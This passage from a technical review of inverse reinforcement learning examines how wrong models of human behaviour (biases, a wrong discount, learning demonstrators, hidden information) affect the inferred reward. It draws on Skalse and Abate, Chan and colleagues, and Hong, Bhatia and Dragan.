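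Skalse and Abate conclude that restricting the set of reward functions leaves their overall results mostly unchanged, but they note that negative results may no longer hold. A negative result needs two non-equivalent reward functions for which f(R₁) = g(R₂) or f(R₁) = f(R₂). If the restricted set C leaves out at least one member of every such pair, the failure no longer occurs.

In the running example, a learner that assumed a discount of 0.95 instead of 0.9 could infer a reward that made the wrong action best in s0. Suppose the learner now knows that only two rewards can differ from zero, the one for a1 in s0 and the loss in y. No two such reward functions differ by shaping. A Boltzmann learner then infers both rewards correctly despite its wrong discount, because x, y and the end state are all worth 0 under either discount. An MCE learner with α = 1 infers a reward of 0.166 for a1 instead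 of 0.2. This fails under ORD, but a small error in the discount now causes only a small error in the reward.

Restricted classes also allow probabilistic guarantees. Suppose the true reward lies in C with probability 0.95, and the learner returns a member of C whenever one fits. If f tolerates g on C, the inferred reward is equivalent to the true one with probability at least 0.95. Skalse and Abate suggest that C could contain the sparse or simple reward functions. The 0.95 is hard to justify, because nobody can observe people's reward functions to see how often they belong to C.

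### Simulated demonstrators with human biases

Chan and colleagues tested how much a wrong model matters when the learner considers only a small set of rewards. They used simulated demonstrators because real people would have required an independent way to find the true reward. Their main experiment used 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and a discount of 0.99. Only transitions out of three of the states could carry a reward, and each of these three rewards had four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. The learner saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and computed the exact probability of each reward function.

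The study included Boltzmann-rational demonstrators and others who exaggerate their control over events, are too optimistic or pessimistic, weigh losses and gains unequally, care mostly about the most intense moment, or discount the future too steeply. It scored the learner by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward function, so lower is better. A learner that gave all 64 reward functions equal probability would score log 64, about 4.16.

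Chan and colleagues compared learners that knew the correct model with learners that always assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. Those that assumed Boltzmann rationality did far worse, and this difference was much larger than the differences between biases among learners that knew the correct model. In some cases, they would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep their prior. A simulated driving task gave the same result.

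In a small grid, for example, a demonstrator that plans only four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because a larger, more distant one is beyond its planning range. The Boltzmann learner assumes that the demonstrator knows about both rewards, so it infers that the distant one cannot be worth much more than the nearby one.

The demonstrators' biases did not themselves make inference harder. When the learner knew the correct model, every type of bias except the unequal weighting of gains and losses had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did. The driving task, which has four possible reward functions, is an example. A uniform belief over the four would score log 4, or 1.386.

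| Demonstrator's planning horizon | Log loss with the correct model |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 |

With a horizon of seven steps, the demonstrator merged in much the same way whatever its reward, so the learner learned almost nothing about that reward. A demonstrator with a shorter horizon sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on how much it valued speed. In the classification's terms, the shorter-horizon model is less ambiguous on this set of rewards.

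The log loss is stricter than ORD or OPT because it penalises a learner for confusing equivalent reward functions. If two of the 64 reward functions are positive multiples of each other, for example, confusing them worsens the score but doesn't change the policy order. An exact Bayesian learner with a wrong model also grows more confident as data accumulate, so it can score worse than the prior even if the reward function it rates most probable is close to the true one. The experiment therefore shows that the default model can give very bad probabilities, but not how often using it would lead to bad actions.

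The same study found that approximate models often work well. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A learner could still do better than the Boltzmann one even if it confused a demonstrator who plans a fixed number of steps with one who discounts too steeply. These results are consistent with the theorem that no standard model tolerates a wrong discount, because that theorem allows every possible reward function. The study allowed rewards on only three states, with four values for each, so it could include few of the shaped rewards on which the theorem's proof depends.

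Finding the right type of bias is a separate problem. Skalse and Abate cite impossibility results by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann for learners that infer both the reward and the behavioural model from the same behaviour. If such a learner just selects the simplest joint explanation, some degenerate explanations will always be available to it.

### The dispute over small modelling errors

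In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a better model of people guarantees a better inferred reward. They found that small, adversarially chosen biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward, but they identified assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. They tested their theory in discrete and continuous control tasks, with both simulated and human data, and concluded that the results supported it.

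Skalse and Abate object to three parts of this analysis. It measures reward error by L2 distance, which does not reflect the policy order. It assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. And many of its results assume strong log-concavity, a condition that Skalse and Abate call "rather opaque" and that Hong and colleagues do not show to be typical.

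Strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of the data's probability, as a function of the reward, curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. It therefore has no flat stretches, and the best-fitting reward is unique. None of the standard models can satisfy this on the full set of reward functions, because shaping changes the reward without changing the probability of the data, so the assumption requires a restricted class of rewards.

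Even within such a class, the curvature depends on how predictable the choices are. In the running example, if the observed frequency of a1 in s0 is one percentage point too low, a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers a gap of 0.16 instead of 0.2. The same error in y reduces the inferred loss from 5 to about 4.1. The curve is flatter when the choice is more predictable, so a proportional bound needs a limit on the size of the rewards.

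The criticism of the L2 distance is right, but the bound still has some use. As in the soundness proof for STARC distances, relying on the wrong reward loses at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest error on any transition, and that error never exceeds the L2 distance. So for any particular true reward, the possible loss shrinks to zero as the L2 error does. But the L2 distance doesn't show whether a loss is large relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. It can also be large when the error is harmless, for example when a wrong β only rescales the reward.

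Both sides agree that small modelling errors can be disastrous, but they disagree about how much this matters in practice, where IRL usually fits a limited number of weights. Hong and colleagues' result is more relevant when there is good reason to trust the chosen features, while Skalse and Abate's results show what can go wrong without such a reason. Neither group has established how often people's biases resemble the adversarial ones.

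### Demonstrators who learn or know more than the record

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, the 2026 paper that criticised earlier work for assuming a fixed policy, is about people who are still learning how a task works. The general definition of tolerance can cover them because f and g may return a sequence of policies, and the lemmas then apply unchanged. The theorems about the three standard models do not directly apply, because each of those models returns a single policy.

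If the learner pools all the data, the demonstrator appears to have one average policy. Suppose the demonstrator's β rises from 0.1 to 1 halfway through its visits to each state. The demonstrator takes the best actions most often throughout, so the average policy does too, and a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 still identifies the best actions. But the learner infers gaps of 0.11 in s0 and 1.4 in y, a ratio of about 13 when the true ratio is 25, so it gets the policy order wrong.

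A demonstrator that starts with false beliefs is more troublesome. Suppose it first believes that a2 in s0 gives a reward of 0.5, and so takes a2 about 57 per cent of the time. After discovering that a2 gives no reward, it takes a1 55 per cent of the time. The pooled data point to the right action only if the mistaken period covers less than about 40 per cent of the visits. With unlimited data, this period would be a negligible share of the visits, so assuming unlimited data hides the problem.

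A learner can draw the wrong conclusion, however much data it has, if the record omits something the demonstrator could see. Suppose that a1 is better by 0.2 on 60 per cent of days, a2 is better by 5 on the others, and the demonstrator can see which kind of day it is. The demonstrator always chooses correctly, so it takes a1 60 per cent of the time, and a Boltzmann learner that cannot see the kind of day infers that a1 is better. But a2 is better by 1.88 on average, so it is the better choice for an assistant that cannot see the kind of day either.

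No other model of the recorded behaviour would solve this. If a1 were better by 5 on its days and a2 by only 0.2 on the others, the demonstrator would behave identically, but a1 would be better on average. The same policy is therefore consistent with average rewards that have different best actions, and a learner given only the policy must be wrong in one of the two cases. The economists' models with hidden payoffs, which Rawat and Rust describe in their 2026 survey, avoid the problem by assuming that the hidden part has the same distribution for every action. Under that assumption, the more frequent action in a single choice is also the better one on average.

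The learner may also be wrong about which options the demonstrator had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, who found that this error can be catastrophic. Skalse and Abate assume that the demonstrator sees the full state, and leave environments with hidden information to future work.
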